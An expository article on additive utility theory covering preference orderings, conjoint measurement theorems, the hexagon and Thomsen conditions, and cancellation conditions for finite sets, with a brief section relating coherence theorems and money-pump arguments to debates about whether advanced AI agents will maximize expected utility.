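# Additive utility representations and coherence theorems for agent preferences

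## Orderings, utility functions and what it means for utility to add up

Decision theorists describe an agent by its preferences, meaning which of any two options it would rather have. A utility function summarizes those preferences by assigning each option a number, with larger numbers for better options. People often write that number as a sum. The utility of a flat might be a number for its size plus a number for its location, the utility of a gamble is a sum over its possible outcomes, and the utility of a savings plan is a sum over years. An agent's preferences may not fit such a sum, and over the past century economists, psychologists and philosophers have proved a family of theorems that give the conditions under which they do.

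The same theorems appear in arguments about advanced AI. Many writers on AI safety have held that a sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it maximized expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). They argue that any other agent is liable to choose plans that leave it worse off by its own standards. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replied that no theorem establishes this. The theory of additive utility and the dispute about AI agents use the same few terms.

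### Ranking two options

An agent's preferences between two options can be defined using a single relation, "at least as good as". The agent strictly prefers A to B if it regards A as at least as good as B but does not regard B as at least as good as A. It is indifferent between them if it regards each as at least as good as the other, and it has a preferential gap if it regards neither as at least as good as the other.

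A preorder is a relation of this sort that is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). A preorder may leave some pairs of options unranked. The completeness axiom forbids this, and a preorder that satisfies it is called a complete ordering, or weak order. Complete orderings in this sense may contain ties, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reserves "complete ordering" for rankings without ties.

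Indifference and a gap look alike from the outside, because in both cases the agent has no strict preference and will pick something if it has to choose. Thornley separates them by sweetening one option, which means improving it slightly. If an agent who cares about money is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one pot will make the agent strictly prefer it. Now suppose the agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album. It may well still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. In that case it cannot have been indifferent to begin with. It prefers the egg with the dollar to the plain egg, so if it had been indifferent between the plain egg and the album, it would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album too.

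This argument is much older than its use for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of it in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and a version in the 1958 work of R. Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied it to a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Some philosophers, including John Broome, hold instead that one of the three ordinary relations does obtain in such cases, but that it is indeterminate which one.

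The test also assumes transitivity. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that someone who trusted completeness more than transitivity could conclude from the same case that transitivity fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives the example of a coffee drinker who faces 1,000 cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. She likes her coffee unsweetened but cannot taste a single grain, so she is indifferent between neighbouring cups and yet prefers the first cup to the last. If she notices only differences of 100 grains or more, she is indifferent between a cup with 150 grains and a cup with 90. She can taste that a cup with 40 grains is better than the 150-grain cup, but she is still indifferent between it and the 90-grain cup. The improvement hasn't broken the tie, although she ranks every pair. So an unbroken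 tie is evidence of a gap only if the agent's indifference is transitive.

Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that if an agent otherwise conforms to expected utility theory, replacing all its indifferences with gaps would leave it no more exploitable than before. To give the distinction between indifference and a gap practical content, he stipulates that a gap persists after at least some slight worsening of an option. It need not persist after every change, and adding enough dollars to one option might well produce a preference in the egg example.

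### Numbers that carry only rank

A function u represents an ordering when, for every pair, A is at least as good as B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Such a function determines the whole ordering, including ties. But any two real numbers are comparable, so no single function can represent an ordering with a gap. One can still look for a function that gives A the larger number whenever the agent strictly prefers A to B. That function will also rank the egg above, below or level with the album, however, so it won't show that the agent's ordering has a gap there. Representing the gap requires a set of functions.

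Any complete and transitive preference ordering over a finite set of options can be represented by a utility function. One such function assigns each option the number of options it is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every option that B is at least as good as, so A's utility is no lower. If A is strictly better than B, A's utility is higher, because A's count also includes A itself and B's does not.

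*Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) notes that a utility function exists for any countable set of options that the agent ranks completely, but is not guaranteed to exist for uncountable sets. The usual counterexample, which goes back to Gérard Debreu in 1954, is a lexicographic ordering, which compares two pairs of real numbers by their first entries and uses the second entries only to break ties. A utility function for this ordering would need a separate, non-overlapping interval of the number line for each possible first entry. Each interval would contain a different rational number, but there are more real numbers than rational numbers, so no such function exists.

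If one utility function represents an agent's preferences, others do too. Suppose an agent prefers tea to water and water to milk. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. The difference between tea and water is 1 in the first case and 98 in the second, but neither number measures anything about the agent. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains that applying any increasing function to a utility function gives another that represents the same preferences. Such a utility function is called ordinal because only the rank order of its values has meaning. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto urged economists to settle for ordinal utility, since nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure.

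### What a sum adds

Suppose each option is a pair (x, y) or a longer list of parts. A utility function is additive when it is a sum with one term for each part, such as f(x) + g(y) for a pair.

Additivity is a property of an ordering, and an ordering is additive if at least one of the functions that represent it is a sum. For example, the function x + y + xy, for non-negative x and y, represents an additive ordering. Adding 1 to it gives (1 + x)(1 + y), and the logarithm of that product is log(1 + x) + log(1 + y). Adding 1 and taking a logarithm are both increasing operations, so the sum ranks pairs in the same order as the original function. The pairs (3, 0) and (1, 1), for instance, tie at 3 under the original function and at log 4 under the sum. An extra unit of x raises the original function by 1 + y, but this dependence on y is an artefact of the formula and does not show that x is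 worth more to an agent with more y.

Some orderings have no additive utility function. Let x be the number of left shoes and y the number of right shoes, and suppose the agent cares only about complete pairs. A second left shoe makes no difference if the agent has one right shoe, but completes a pair if it has two. No sum of a term for x and a term for y can represent this ordering, because the term for right shoes is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels, so a second left shoe would have to matter in both cases or in neither. The ordering violates a condition that Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, calls coordinate independence: if two options share a part, replacing it with the same alternative in both leaves their ranking unchanged. This condition is also called separability or the sure-thing principle, and every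 additive ordering satisfies it. It is harder to prove which further conditions guarantee an additive representation, and the answer depends on how many parts there are.

An additive representation, when one exists, determines its terms far more tightly than a ranking determines a utility function, because steps in one variable can be measured against steps in the other. In the earlier example, x + y + xy, the agent is indifferent between (0, 1) and (1, 0), so in any additive representation, raising x from 0 to 1 must add as much utility as raising y from 0 to 1. The agent is also indifferent between (1, 1) and (3, 0), so raising x from 1 to 3 adds the same amount again, and between (3, 1) and (7, 0), so raising x from 3 to 7 does too. The points 0, 1, 3 and 7 are therefore equally spaced in utility in every additive representation, as they are under log(1 + x). Smaller steps in y give more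 closely spaced points, and small enough steps determine the whole of f once a zero and a unit are chosen.

The only remaining freedom is to add a constant to each term and multiply all the terms by the same positive factor. The constants may differ, since each shifts every option's total by the same amount. The factor must be the same because rescaling one term alone can change the ranking. An agent with utility log(1 + x) + log(1 + y) is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 2 log(1 + x) + log(1 + y) would rank (1, 0) higher. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) gives exact conditions for a result of this kind. The terms must be continuous functions on a connected space (roughly, one without breaks), at least two of them must vary, and every combination of values that the terms can take separately must also occur jointly. If two such sums give the same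 overall ranking, and each term ranks the options the same way as its counterpart, then each term is a rescaled and shifted copy of its counterpart. On a finite set of options, there may be no smaller utility differences to measure with, and the ranking can leave the terms much less tightly determined.

Economists call a utility function cardinal when it is unique up to scale and origin in this way. The standard comparison is temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but on either scale the step from 41°C to 43°C is as large as the step from 27°C to 29°C. Changing the scale preserves the relative sizes of differences but not the ratios of utilities, so calling one outcome "twice as good" as another is meaningless.

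The steps from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 7 are equal in the sense that either would compensate the agent for the same loss of y. The agent may still want one improvement more intensely than the other. Wakker treats strength of preference as a separate ordering over pairs of options, which compares whether the agent prefers a to b at least as strongly as c to d. Under suitable conditions, the difference U(a) − U(b) represents that ordering. Mathematically, this is another additive representation, with the terms U(a) and −U(b), but this U need not match the terms derived from trade-offs. The uniqueness also holds only among sums. The formula x + y + xy still represents the original ordering, but its differences don't have the same meaning.

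The parts can be amounts of goods, but they can also be attributes of a single outcome, such as the size and rent of a flat. They can be what the agent gets under different chance events, with one term for rain and another for dry weather. For consumption over time, there is one term per year. The sum can also run over whole systems that the agent values, each with its own total. If an agent consists of subagents, which are parts with their own preferences, its utility may be a weighted sum of theirs.

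Several of these sums can appear at once. In *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, Mongin and Pivato (2015) arrange amounts in a table, for example with a row for each person and a column for each state of the world. They require the overall ranking of tables to respect a separate ranking of each row and of each column. Given continuity, a preference for more over less in each cell, and some conditions on which tables are possible, the value of a table must be a sum over all its cells. They add that readers can take this as a characterization or as an impossibility result, depending on whether they find the sum acceptable.

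### Three kinds of claim

Arguments that agents should have, or will have, utility functions rely on three kinds of claim, and many of the problems with these arguments come from failing to distinguish the three.

A representation theorem proves that an ordering has a representation of a given form if, or exactly if, it satisfies certain axioms. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that preferences over lotteries have an expected-utility representation exactly when they are complete, transitive, independent (mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not reverse their ranking) and continuous (roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else). *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) emphasizes how compact this representation is, since one number per outcome is enough to encode preferences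 over uncountably many lotteries. The theorem does not show what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom.

Theorems about dominated strategies do concern losses. A strategy is dominated when some available alternative is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Under the assumptions of the complete class theorem, a policy for choosing actions based on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so nobody can use it to argue that an agent must have them.

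A money-pump argument combines a story about trades with premises about how agents choose. In Gustafsson's opening story, a job candidate prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time, so the candidate ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

A candidate who knows the whole schedule in advance can avoid the loss if only the last swap costs money. She foresees that if she holds B she will pay to get A back, so the second swap amounts to giving up C for A minus the fee. She declines it and keeps C. Gustafsson repairs the argument by putting the fee on the first offer. The candidate foresees that turning this offer down would leave her with B, and she prefers A minus the fee to B, so she pays at once for a contract she could have kept for free.

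The repaired version still needs its premises. The agent reasons backwards from later choices to earlier ones, and only the options still open bear on each choice. Knowingly paying for what one could have kept is irrational. And if some preferences would force an agent into irrationality in any possible situation, however unlikely, they are irrational everywhere. One can reject any of these without contradicting oneself, which is why Thornley insists that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems. (Writers disagree about which results deserve the name "coherence theorem"; one review of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* calls it debatable whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's qualifies.)

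Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires the axioms. AI safety writers have wanted to predict that sufficiently advanced systems will satisfy them. To get from Gustafsson's conclusion to that prediction, they need a further premise about what such systems will be like.

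## Adding over the attributes of an outcome

One can measure length by laying rods end to end and counting them, and weight by adding objects to the pan of a balance. Nobody can do the same with the location of a flat, or with the value someone attaches to it. Luce and Suppes report in *Representational Measurement Theory* that by the 1940s a number of physicists and philosophers had concluded from such difficulties that psychologists could not measure anything in a scientifically sound way.

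The theory of additive conjoint measurement avoids this difficulty by measuring two or more attributes together, finding how much of one makes up for a given change in another. *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (Debreu 1959, printed in 1960) proved a theorem of this kind for attributes that vary continuously. In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey gave axioms for two attributes without mentioning continuity. In 1971 Luce, David Krantz, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky covered any number of attributes in *Foundations of Measurement*.

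### What the theorem requires

Each option is a list (x₁, …, xₙ) with one entry per attribute. Every combination of entries has to count as an option, even, if the options are flats, a combination that no flat on the market has.

Wakker gives Debreu's theorem in a slightly more general form. Suppose each attribute varies over a connected space and at least three attributes matter. Then an ordering has a continuous additive representation V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ) if and only if it is complete, transitive, continuous and independent.

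Any numerical utility implies completeness and transitivity, but both are substantial assumptions about an agent. Johnston (1966), in *The Conjoint Measurement Problem*, calls transitivity "often quite optimistic" in economic research, where particular combinations of goods can induce preferences in peculiar ways. He illustrates a failure of completeness with surveys in which several voters rank candidates. The rankings don't show whether one voter prefers her candidate more strongly than another voter prefers his.

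Independence requires that an entry shared by two options not affect their ranking. The shoe example violated this condition. Applied repeatedly, the condition covers any number of shared entries. So an agent that prefers the larger of two flats in one location must prefer the larger in every location, and each attribute has its own ranking. W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that a weaker form of independence is enough for Debreu's result.

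An attribute is "essential" if changing it sometimes makes an option better or worse. If only one attribute is essential, there is nothing to trade it against, so any increasing function of it can serve as the utility, and the size of a difference in utility has no meaning.

Continuity requires that, for any option B, the set of options at least as good as B and the set of options at most as good as B are both closed, meaning they include their boundaries. A space is connected if it cannot be divided into two separate closed pieces. An interval of real numbers is connected, while the whole numbers and the rational numbers are not.

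The algebraic version replaces continuity and connectedness with two other axioms, the first of which is restricted solvability. Suppose one size would make a flat in the suburbs at least as good as B, and another size would make it at most as good as B. Then some size must make it exactly as good as B. This follows from Debreu's assumptions. By completeness, every size makes the suburban flat at least as good as B or at most as good as B. Both sets of sizes are closed, by continuity, and neither is empty. A connected range can't be divided into two nonempty closed sets that don't overlap, so some size is in both sets and makes the flat exactly as good as B.

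Luce and Tukey originally assumed unrestricted solvability, a stronger condition under which adjusting a single attribute can always produce a tie with any option. Johnston points out that the attributes must then be unbounded, because each adjustment creates a new option that requires a further adjustment.

The second algebraic axiom, the Archimedean axiom, requires that enough equal steps in one attribute, however small, exceed any given improvement. An agent can violate it when comparing plans for two hospitals, where the outcome at each hospital is a number of lives saved and an amount of money saved. The agent ranks plans by total lives saved and uses total money saved only to break ties. A dollar saved at the first hospital is an improvement, but no number of dollars outweighs a life. No sum of real-valued terms can reproduce this ranking, because if a dollar had any positive utility,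 enough dollars would outweigh a life.

Completeness, transitivity, independence and the Archimedean axiom are necessary for an agent to have an additive utility. Solvability and connectedness are structural assumptions, which require the set of options to be rich enough for the proof. Suppose an agent's utility for a flat is its size plus a fixed bonus for a balcony. The agent may rank a slightly larger flat without a balcony above a small flat without one but below the same small flat with one. Since the small flat must either have a balcony or not, neither version ties with the larger flat, and solvability fails even though the utility is a sum. Continuity is necessary only for a sum whose terms are continuous. Theorists accept structural assumptions because the known necessary and sufficient conditions, which Jean-Yves Jaffray found for infinite sets in 1974, are very hard to test.

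### Building the scale

Suppose the agent again orders pairs by x + y + xy, and an observer doesn't know the formula but can find out how the agent ranks any two pairs. The observer picks a step in y, say from 0 to 1, and uses it to measure equal steps in x. Starting from x = 0, the observer moves from each point x to the value x′ that makes (x′, 0) exactly as good as (x, 1). Here x′ = 2x + 1, which gives the equally spaced points 0, 1, 3 and 7 from the previous section. The observer can assign them the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3.

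A series of marks like this is a standard sequence. Luce and Suppes give the centimetre marks on a ruler as an example.

To measure values between the marks, the observer uses a shorter rod. If the step in y runs from 0 to 0.1, then 7 whole steps fit between x = 0 and x = 1, and 18 fit between x = 0 and x = 5. The utility of 5 is therefore roughly 18/7, or 2.57, times the utility of 1. With a step from 0 to 0.01, the counts are 69 and 180, and the ratio is 2.61. As the rod shrinks, the ratio approaches the base-2 logarithm of 6, about 2.585. This fits the additive form found earlier, in which the term for x was log(1 + x). Solvability guarantees that each new mark exists as long as the attribute extends far enough, and the Archimedean axiom keeps the counts finite. To put y on the same scale, the observer gives each y the utility of the x for which (x, 0) is as good as (0, y).

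The observer's only arbitrary choices were a zero for each attribute and a common unit, so the representation is unique up to scale and origin. Any other additive representation of the same preferences has terms αV₁ + β₁, …, αVₙ + βₙ, where α is positive and the same for every attribute.

One can also write an additive ordering as a product. Luce (1965) gives the example of kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the velocity. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term for mass and one for velocity. Luce and Narens (1983) consider the two forms equally satisfactory and say the product is just the convention in physics. The factors of a product are unique up to a positive multiplier and a positive power.

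In 1860 Gustav Fechner had also tried to build a scale out of small steps, measuring the distance between two sensations by counting the just noticeable differences between them. But Luce and Suppes object that he merely postulated that these differences were equal. In conjoint measurement, two steps count as equal if the same change in another attribute compensates for either one. One can then test whether the steps are still equal when measured against a different change in that attribute.

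Johnston describes how such a check could work for the loudness of tones. An experimenter has one dial for frequency and one for intensity, and a listener reports only which of two tones is louder. Beginning from a starting tone, the experimenter marks one step on each dial so that taking either step alone produces an equally loud tone. She then marks a second step on each dial so that two steps of frequency, two steps of intensity, and one step of each all sound equally loud. She chose the marks to produce these ties, so they don't test additivity. The first real test is that, if loudness is additive in the two attributes, two steps of frequency and one of intensity must sound as loud as one of frequency and two of intensity.

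### Why two attributes need a further condition

On a grid, the tones in this test form a hexagon around the tone that is one step up on both dials. For the ordering x + y + xy, the centre is (1, 1) and the corners are (1, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3), (0, 3) and (0, 1). The corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie at 1, and (3, 0) and (0, 3) tie with the centre at 3. The remaining corners, (3, 1) and (1, 3), tie at 7, so the hexagon closes. The hexagon condition requires every such hexagon to close, wherever it starts and whatever its size. Wakker bases the central theorem of *Additive Representations of Preferences* on this condition.

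The condition comes from geometry. Through each point of the plane one can draw a vertical line, a horizontal line and an indifference curve, which joins equally good options. An additive utility exists if one can stretch the two axes so that the indifference curves become parallel straight lines. According to the summary of the Debreu paper, Gerhard Thomsen had already worked out which families of curves a transformation can straighten in this way. He assumed that the curves were differentiable, and Wilhelm Blaschke later removed that assumption.

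With only two attributes, independence alone doesn't guarantee that the hexagons close. Suppose an agent has x litres of one ingredient and y litres of another. Each litre is worth 1 by itself, and every litre of the first that the agent can mix with a litre of the second adds a bonus of 1. The utility is U = x + y + min(x, y). Gonzales (2013) uses this function as a counterexample in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*. More of either ingredient is better whatever the amount of the other, so independence holds. The ordering is also continuous.

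The hexagon around (1, 1) happens to close because U treats the two ingredients alike, but the one around (1, 3) doesn't close. Its corners (1, 1) and (0, 3) tie at 3, and (3, 1) and (0, 5) tie with the centre at 5. The last two corners, (3, 3) and (1, 5), would also have to tie, but their values are 9 and 7. So checking a single hexagon can miss the problem.

The Thomsen condition is a more general form of the same test. It requires that if (a, t) ties with (b, s), and (b, v) ties with (c, t), then (a, v) ties with (c, s). Every additive utility satisfies this, because adding the two equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives the third. In the example, (0, 3) ties with (1, 1) at 3, and (1, 5) ties with (2, 3) at 7. If U had an additive form f(x) + g(y), these ties would mean that

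f(0) + g(3) = f(1) + g(1)

f(1) + g(5) = f(2) + g(3)

Adding the equations and cancelling f(1) and g(3) gives f(0) + g(5) = f(2) + g(1), so (0, 5) would have to tie with (2, 1). But their values are 5 and 4. No increasing transformation of U is additive either, since it would preserve the two ties and still give (0, 5) and (2, 1) different values.

With two attributes, the theorem needs the Thomsen condition as well as independence. (Luce and Tukey's cancellation axiom has the same form, with "at least as good as" in place of the ties.) Wakker shows that triple cancellation, under which three comparisons imply a fourth, can replace both conditions.

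With three attributes, independence implies the Thomsen condition. To see why, suppose the agent also cares about money, independence holds for all three attributes, and the two ties above still hold at any fixed amount of money. Let m be the amount of money that makes up for a fall from 3 litres to 1 litre of the second ingredient. By independence, m doesn't depend on how much of the first ingredient the agent has.

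The agent is indifferent between (0, 3), (1, 1), and (0, 1) plus m. So m is worth one litre of the first ingredient when the agent has 1 litre of the second. By independence, it is worth the same when the agent has 5 litres of the second, so (0, 5) plus m ties with (1, 5). (1, 5) ties with (2, 3), which ties with (2, 1) plus m. So (0, 5) plus m ties with (2, 1) plus m. By independence, the tie remains when m is taken away, so (0, 5) ties with (2, 1), as the Thomsen condition requires.

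The agent with the mixing bonus can't satisfy independence once money is added as a third attribute. If it has none of the first ingredient, it loses 2 units of value when the second falls from 3 litres to 1. If it has 2 litres of the first, it loses 3, because it can no longer mix as much. The price it puts on the same change therefore depends on how much of the first ingredient it has. With only two attributes, independence doesn't require this price to be fixed, because it only compares options that share one entry and differ in the other.

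The argument relies on solvability to guarantee that the sum m exists. If the available amounts of money are too small to make up for two litres, the same argument can be made with smaller steps. The argument fails if the third attribute cannot make up for even a small change in the others.

### Continuity or solvability

Wakker argues that the algebraic assumptions are preferable to the topological ones because they apply to more cases. If three attributes each take the values 1, 2 and 3, and the agent ranks triples by their sum, restricted solvability and the other algebraic axioms hold. The same is true if the attributes are rational numbers. Debreu's theorem covers neither case, because a continuous function on a connected space that takes two different values must take all of the uncountably many values in between. Debreu also assumed that the spaces are separable (roughly, that countably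 many points come arbitrarily close to all the others), which the algebraic proof doesn't need.

Debreu's theorem had the advantage of guaranteeing that the terms of the sum are continuous, which Krantz and his co-authors had not proved. Wakker mistakenly believed that they had, and he relied on the result in a 1986 paper. His 1988 paper grew out of repairing the omission. In it he proves that the terms of any additive representation are continuous if the ordering is continuous, the spaces are connected and at least two attributes matter.

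The proof is by contradiction. Suppose V₁ jumps, so that its values leave a gap. If two entries of another attribute had utilities that differed by less than the width of the gap, one could use that difference to construct an option that only a value of V₁ inside the gap could match. Solvability guarantees that such a value exists, which is impossible, so different utilities within any other attribute must be at least the width of the gap apart. An attribute that matters then has utilities with empty space between them, which splits its range into two closed pieces and contradicts the assumption that the range is connected.

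Wakker's other argument is that continuity and solvability can be more than harmless technicalities, even though no finite set of observations can refute either taken alone. In his example, a person ranks triples of numbers using only whether each number is positive, zero or negative. In the first two attributes these count as 1, 0 and −1, and in the third they count as 5, 0 and −5. The person ranks triples by their total, except that when the third entries are equally good, a positive first entry with a zero second entry beats a zero first entry with a positive second entry.

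A scientist observes how this person ranks all 27 triples made up of −1, 0 and 1. The triples (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0) tie, so in an additive utility the step from −1 to 0 is worth the same in the first two attributes. The triples (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) also tie, so the step from −1 to 1 is worth the same in both. The step from 0 to 1 must then be worth the same in both too, so (1, 0, 0) should tie with (0, 1, 0), but the person strictly prefers (1, 0, 0).

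So three observations rule out an additive utility. But the 27 rankings don't violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and some continuous ordering of all triples agrees with all of them. The axioms are false only in combination. The third attribute can't serve the purpose that money did above, because its smallest step is worth 5 and the first two attributes together range over only 4. Finding independence at a few levels of three attributes and then citing Debreu's theorem therefore doesn't show that the utility is additive.

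This problem affects both versions of the theorem, and Wakker claims only that the algebraic version makes it somewhat easier to locate. That version replaces continuity with the Archimedean axiom, which he considers purely technical in this setting, and solvability, which can have empirical content. Louis Narens gives an example with different axioms in which the Archimedean axiom also has empirical content. Gerhard Fuhrken and Marcel Richter made continuity purely technical, but only by requiring all of the infinitely many cancellation conditions. Wakker also finds solvability easier to relate to actual preferences than connectedness, though he offers this as a personal opinion and knew of no experiments on the question.

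### Attributes that come in steps

In medical decisions, life expectancy and money can vary more or less continuously, but a state of health usually can't. Gonzales shows that an additive utility exists if the ordering is complete, transitive, independent and Archimedean, and two of the attributes satisfy unrestricted solvability and the Thomsen condition. The other attributes can be arbitrarily coarse. The utility is unique up to scale and origin.

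The proof follows the steps one might take to assess such a utility in practice. The first step is to hold the state of health fixed and build the sum for money and years of life. The second is to choose a reference state of health and find how many years of life would make up for moving from it to each other state. By independence, this number of years doesn't depend on the amount of money. It doesn't depend on the remaining attributes either, because money can compensate for any change in them.

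Solvability in one attribute does not guarantee an additive utility, even when the Thomsen condition holds. Gonzales constructs an ordering of pairs (x, y) in which x is any real number and y is 0, 2, 4 or 6. When y is 0, 2 or 4, the utility is x + y. When y is 6, it is about x + 6, with a small ripple that repeats whenever x increases by 2. The pair (0, 6) ties with (2, 4) at 6, so raising y from 4 to 6 is worth two units of x. If utility were additive, (0.5, 6) would therefore tie with (2.5, 4), but their values are 6.625 and 6.5. The ordering still satisfies the Thomsen condition because trade-offs between the lower levels shift x only by multiples of 2, which leave the ripple unchanged.

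If three attributes satisfy unrestricted solvability, independence implies the Thomsen condition, so one needn't assume the condition separately. Gonzales shows that it isn't enough for the third attribute to affect preferences. He constructs an ordering in which two attributes vary over all real numbers and the third has only two levels. The ordering satisfies independence but violates the Thomsen condition, because two levels of the third attribute can't compensate for every small change in the other two.

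Unrestricted solvability is a strong assumption, since it means that enough money could make up for any loss of health. In *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, Gonzales studies three attributes, two of which satisfy only restricted solvability. The same axioms no longer suffice in this case. Let x₁ and x₂ range from 1 to 2, and let the third attribute have two levels. The utility is ⅞(x₁ + x₂) at the lower level and [⅞(x₁ + x₂)]² at the upper level. Both levels rank the pairs (x₁, x₂) the same way, and independence holds.

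The option (2, 1.5) at the lower level ties with (1, 1) at the upper level. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 3.5 for the first and 2 for the second, so the upper level would have to be worth 1.5 more than the lower level. But (2, 2) at the lower level ties with an option at the upper level whose entries sum to about 2.14, which makes the difference about 1.86. Independence can't rule out this conflict, because tied options at different levels never have an entry in common. Gonzales therefore adds a "scaling" axiom, which requires that a change in the first two attributes be worth the same at every level of the third. Every additive utility satisfies this axiom, and adding it guarantees that an additive utility exists.

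An additive utility may not be unique. Suppose x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1, the third attribute has levels 0, 4 and 9, and the agent ranks options by the sum of all three. The first two attributes together add at most 2, which is less than the gap between any two levels. No gain in them can make up for dropping a level, so the agent is never indifferent between options at different levels. Replacing the terms 0, 4 and 9 with 0, 100 and 1,000 therefore leaves every comparison unchanged, as would any three numbers that each exceed the one before by more than 2. The terms for x₁ and x₂ remain unique up to scale and origin.

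Gonzales shows that, in general, uniqueness holds within groups of levels that such ties connect, but fails between the groups. If the levels were 0, 1, 9 and 10, ties would connect the first two and also the last two. The difference within each pair would have to be 1, but the distance between the pairs could be anything large enough to keep their totals apart. An agent that would accept no available sum of money for a worse state of health is in this position. Its preferences determine which state is better, but set only a lower limit on how much better.

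## Finite sets of options

An experimenter can ask an agent only finitely many questions. If she presents twenty flats, there may be none whose size exactly makes up for a worse location, and then she can't construct even the first step of a standard sequence. *A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility* defends the restriction to finite sets, arguing that infinite sets are an idealization without a firm foundation until someone shows that choice can be measured quantitatively at all.

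On a finite set, we don't need solvability or continuity and can ask directly whether suitable numbers exist. We don't need the Archimedean axiom either. Even the agent that puts lives before money has an additive utility on a finite list, because a life only needs a higher utility than all the money on the list combined. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko, 2011) turns a lexicographic ordering into a sum in this way, using the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each of which exceeds the total of all the smaller ones.

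### A system of inequalities

Suppose an agent ranks all the bundles that one can make from a few items. A bundle contains at most one of each item and may be empty. An additive utility gives each item a value and each bundle the total value of its items.

Each comparison gives a linear inequality in the unknown item values. If the agent prefers the bundle ac to the single item d, the values must satisfy a + c > d. A tie gives two weak inequalities, one in each direction. The ordering has an additive utility exactly when some set of values satisfies all of these inequalities. For flats, there is one unknown for each size and one for each location. Fishburn's *Additive measurement* covers both cases by treating a flat as a bundle with exactly one entry from each attribute.

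One can solve such a system by eliminating the unknowns one at a time. Every inequality that contains d sets either a lower or an upper bound on d. A suitable d exists if every lower bound is compatible with every upper bound, and these new conditions no longer contain d. Once all the unknowns are eliminated, only statements such as 0 ≥ 0 or 0 > 0 remain, and the system has a solution unless 0 > 0 is among them. Each step consists of adding inequalities, sometimes after multiplying them by whole numbers. So if 0 > 0 appears, it is a sum of the agent's comparisons, some perhaps counted more than once. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of elimination to prove that its axioms for adding probabilities are complete.

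Results of this form are known as theorems of the alternative: either the system has a solution or some of its inequalities add up to a contradiction. For an agent's preferences, the contradiction is a list of comparisons

A₁ at least as good as B₁, …, Aₖ at least as good as Bₖ

in which at least one preference is strict and every item occurs as often among the A's as among the B's. Whatever the items are worth, the two sides have the same total value, so the A's can't be worth more. The logician Dana Scott's cancellation conditions of 1964 forbid such lists, with one condition for each length k. A complete ordering of a finite set has an additive utility if and only if it satisfies all of them.

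A violation of transitivity, with A at least as good as B, B at least as good as C, and C strictly better than A, is a list of length three in which each bundle occurs once on each side. Independence rules out violations of length two, because if two comparisons balance, removing the items that the two sides of each comparison share leaves the same pair of bundles in opposite orders. Wakker's person who ranked 27 triples violated a condition of length three. Fishburn notes that the usual theorems for rich sets need only conditions with two or three comparisons. Finite sets can require conditions with more comparisons.

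### Five items without values

These results come from the study of probability, where the items are possible states of the world, the bundles are events, and the ranking is by likelihood. Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, traces the central question to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who asked in 1951 whether independence guarantees that some probabilities fit the ranking. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five states, which applies equally to preferences over bundles. According to *de Finetti Lattices and Magog Triangles* (2019), social choice theorists study the same orderings under the name "completely separable preferences".

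Call the items a, b, c, d and e, and suppose the agent has these four preferences:

- d is worse than ac
- bc is worse than ad
- ae is worse than cd
- acd is worse than be

Across the four inequalities, a, c and d each occur twice on the worse side and twice on the better side, and b and e each occur once on each side. Adding the inequalities therefore gives 0 > 0, so no item values can satisfy all four.

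Adding the inequalities in pairs shows the conflict. The first two give d + b + c < 2a + c + d, so b is worth less than 2a. The last two give 2a + c + d + e < b + c + d + e, so b is worth more than 2a. Independence doesn't rule this out, because no bundle contains two a's and so the agent never compares b with two a's.

This can't happen with three comparisons. If three comparisons balance, any two of them add up to the reverse of the third, and independence and transitivity already determine how the agent must rank the two bundles in it. Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011), in *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*, therefore call the condition of length four the first nontrivial one.

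The counterexample also needs a ranking of the other bundles that satisfies independence. Maclagan gives one that differs only slightly from an additive ordering. With her items relabelled to match the ones here, the additive ordering comes from the values a = 7, b = 16, c = 10, d = 20 and e = 22. It agrees with the last three preferences, where the totals are 26 and 27, 29 and 30, and 37 and 38. It disagrees with the first, because ac is worth 17 and d is worth 20.

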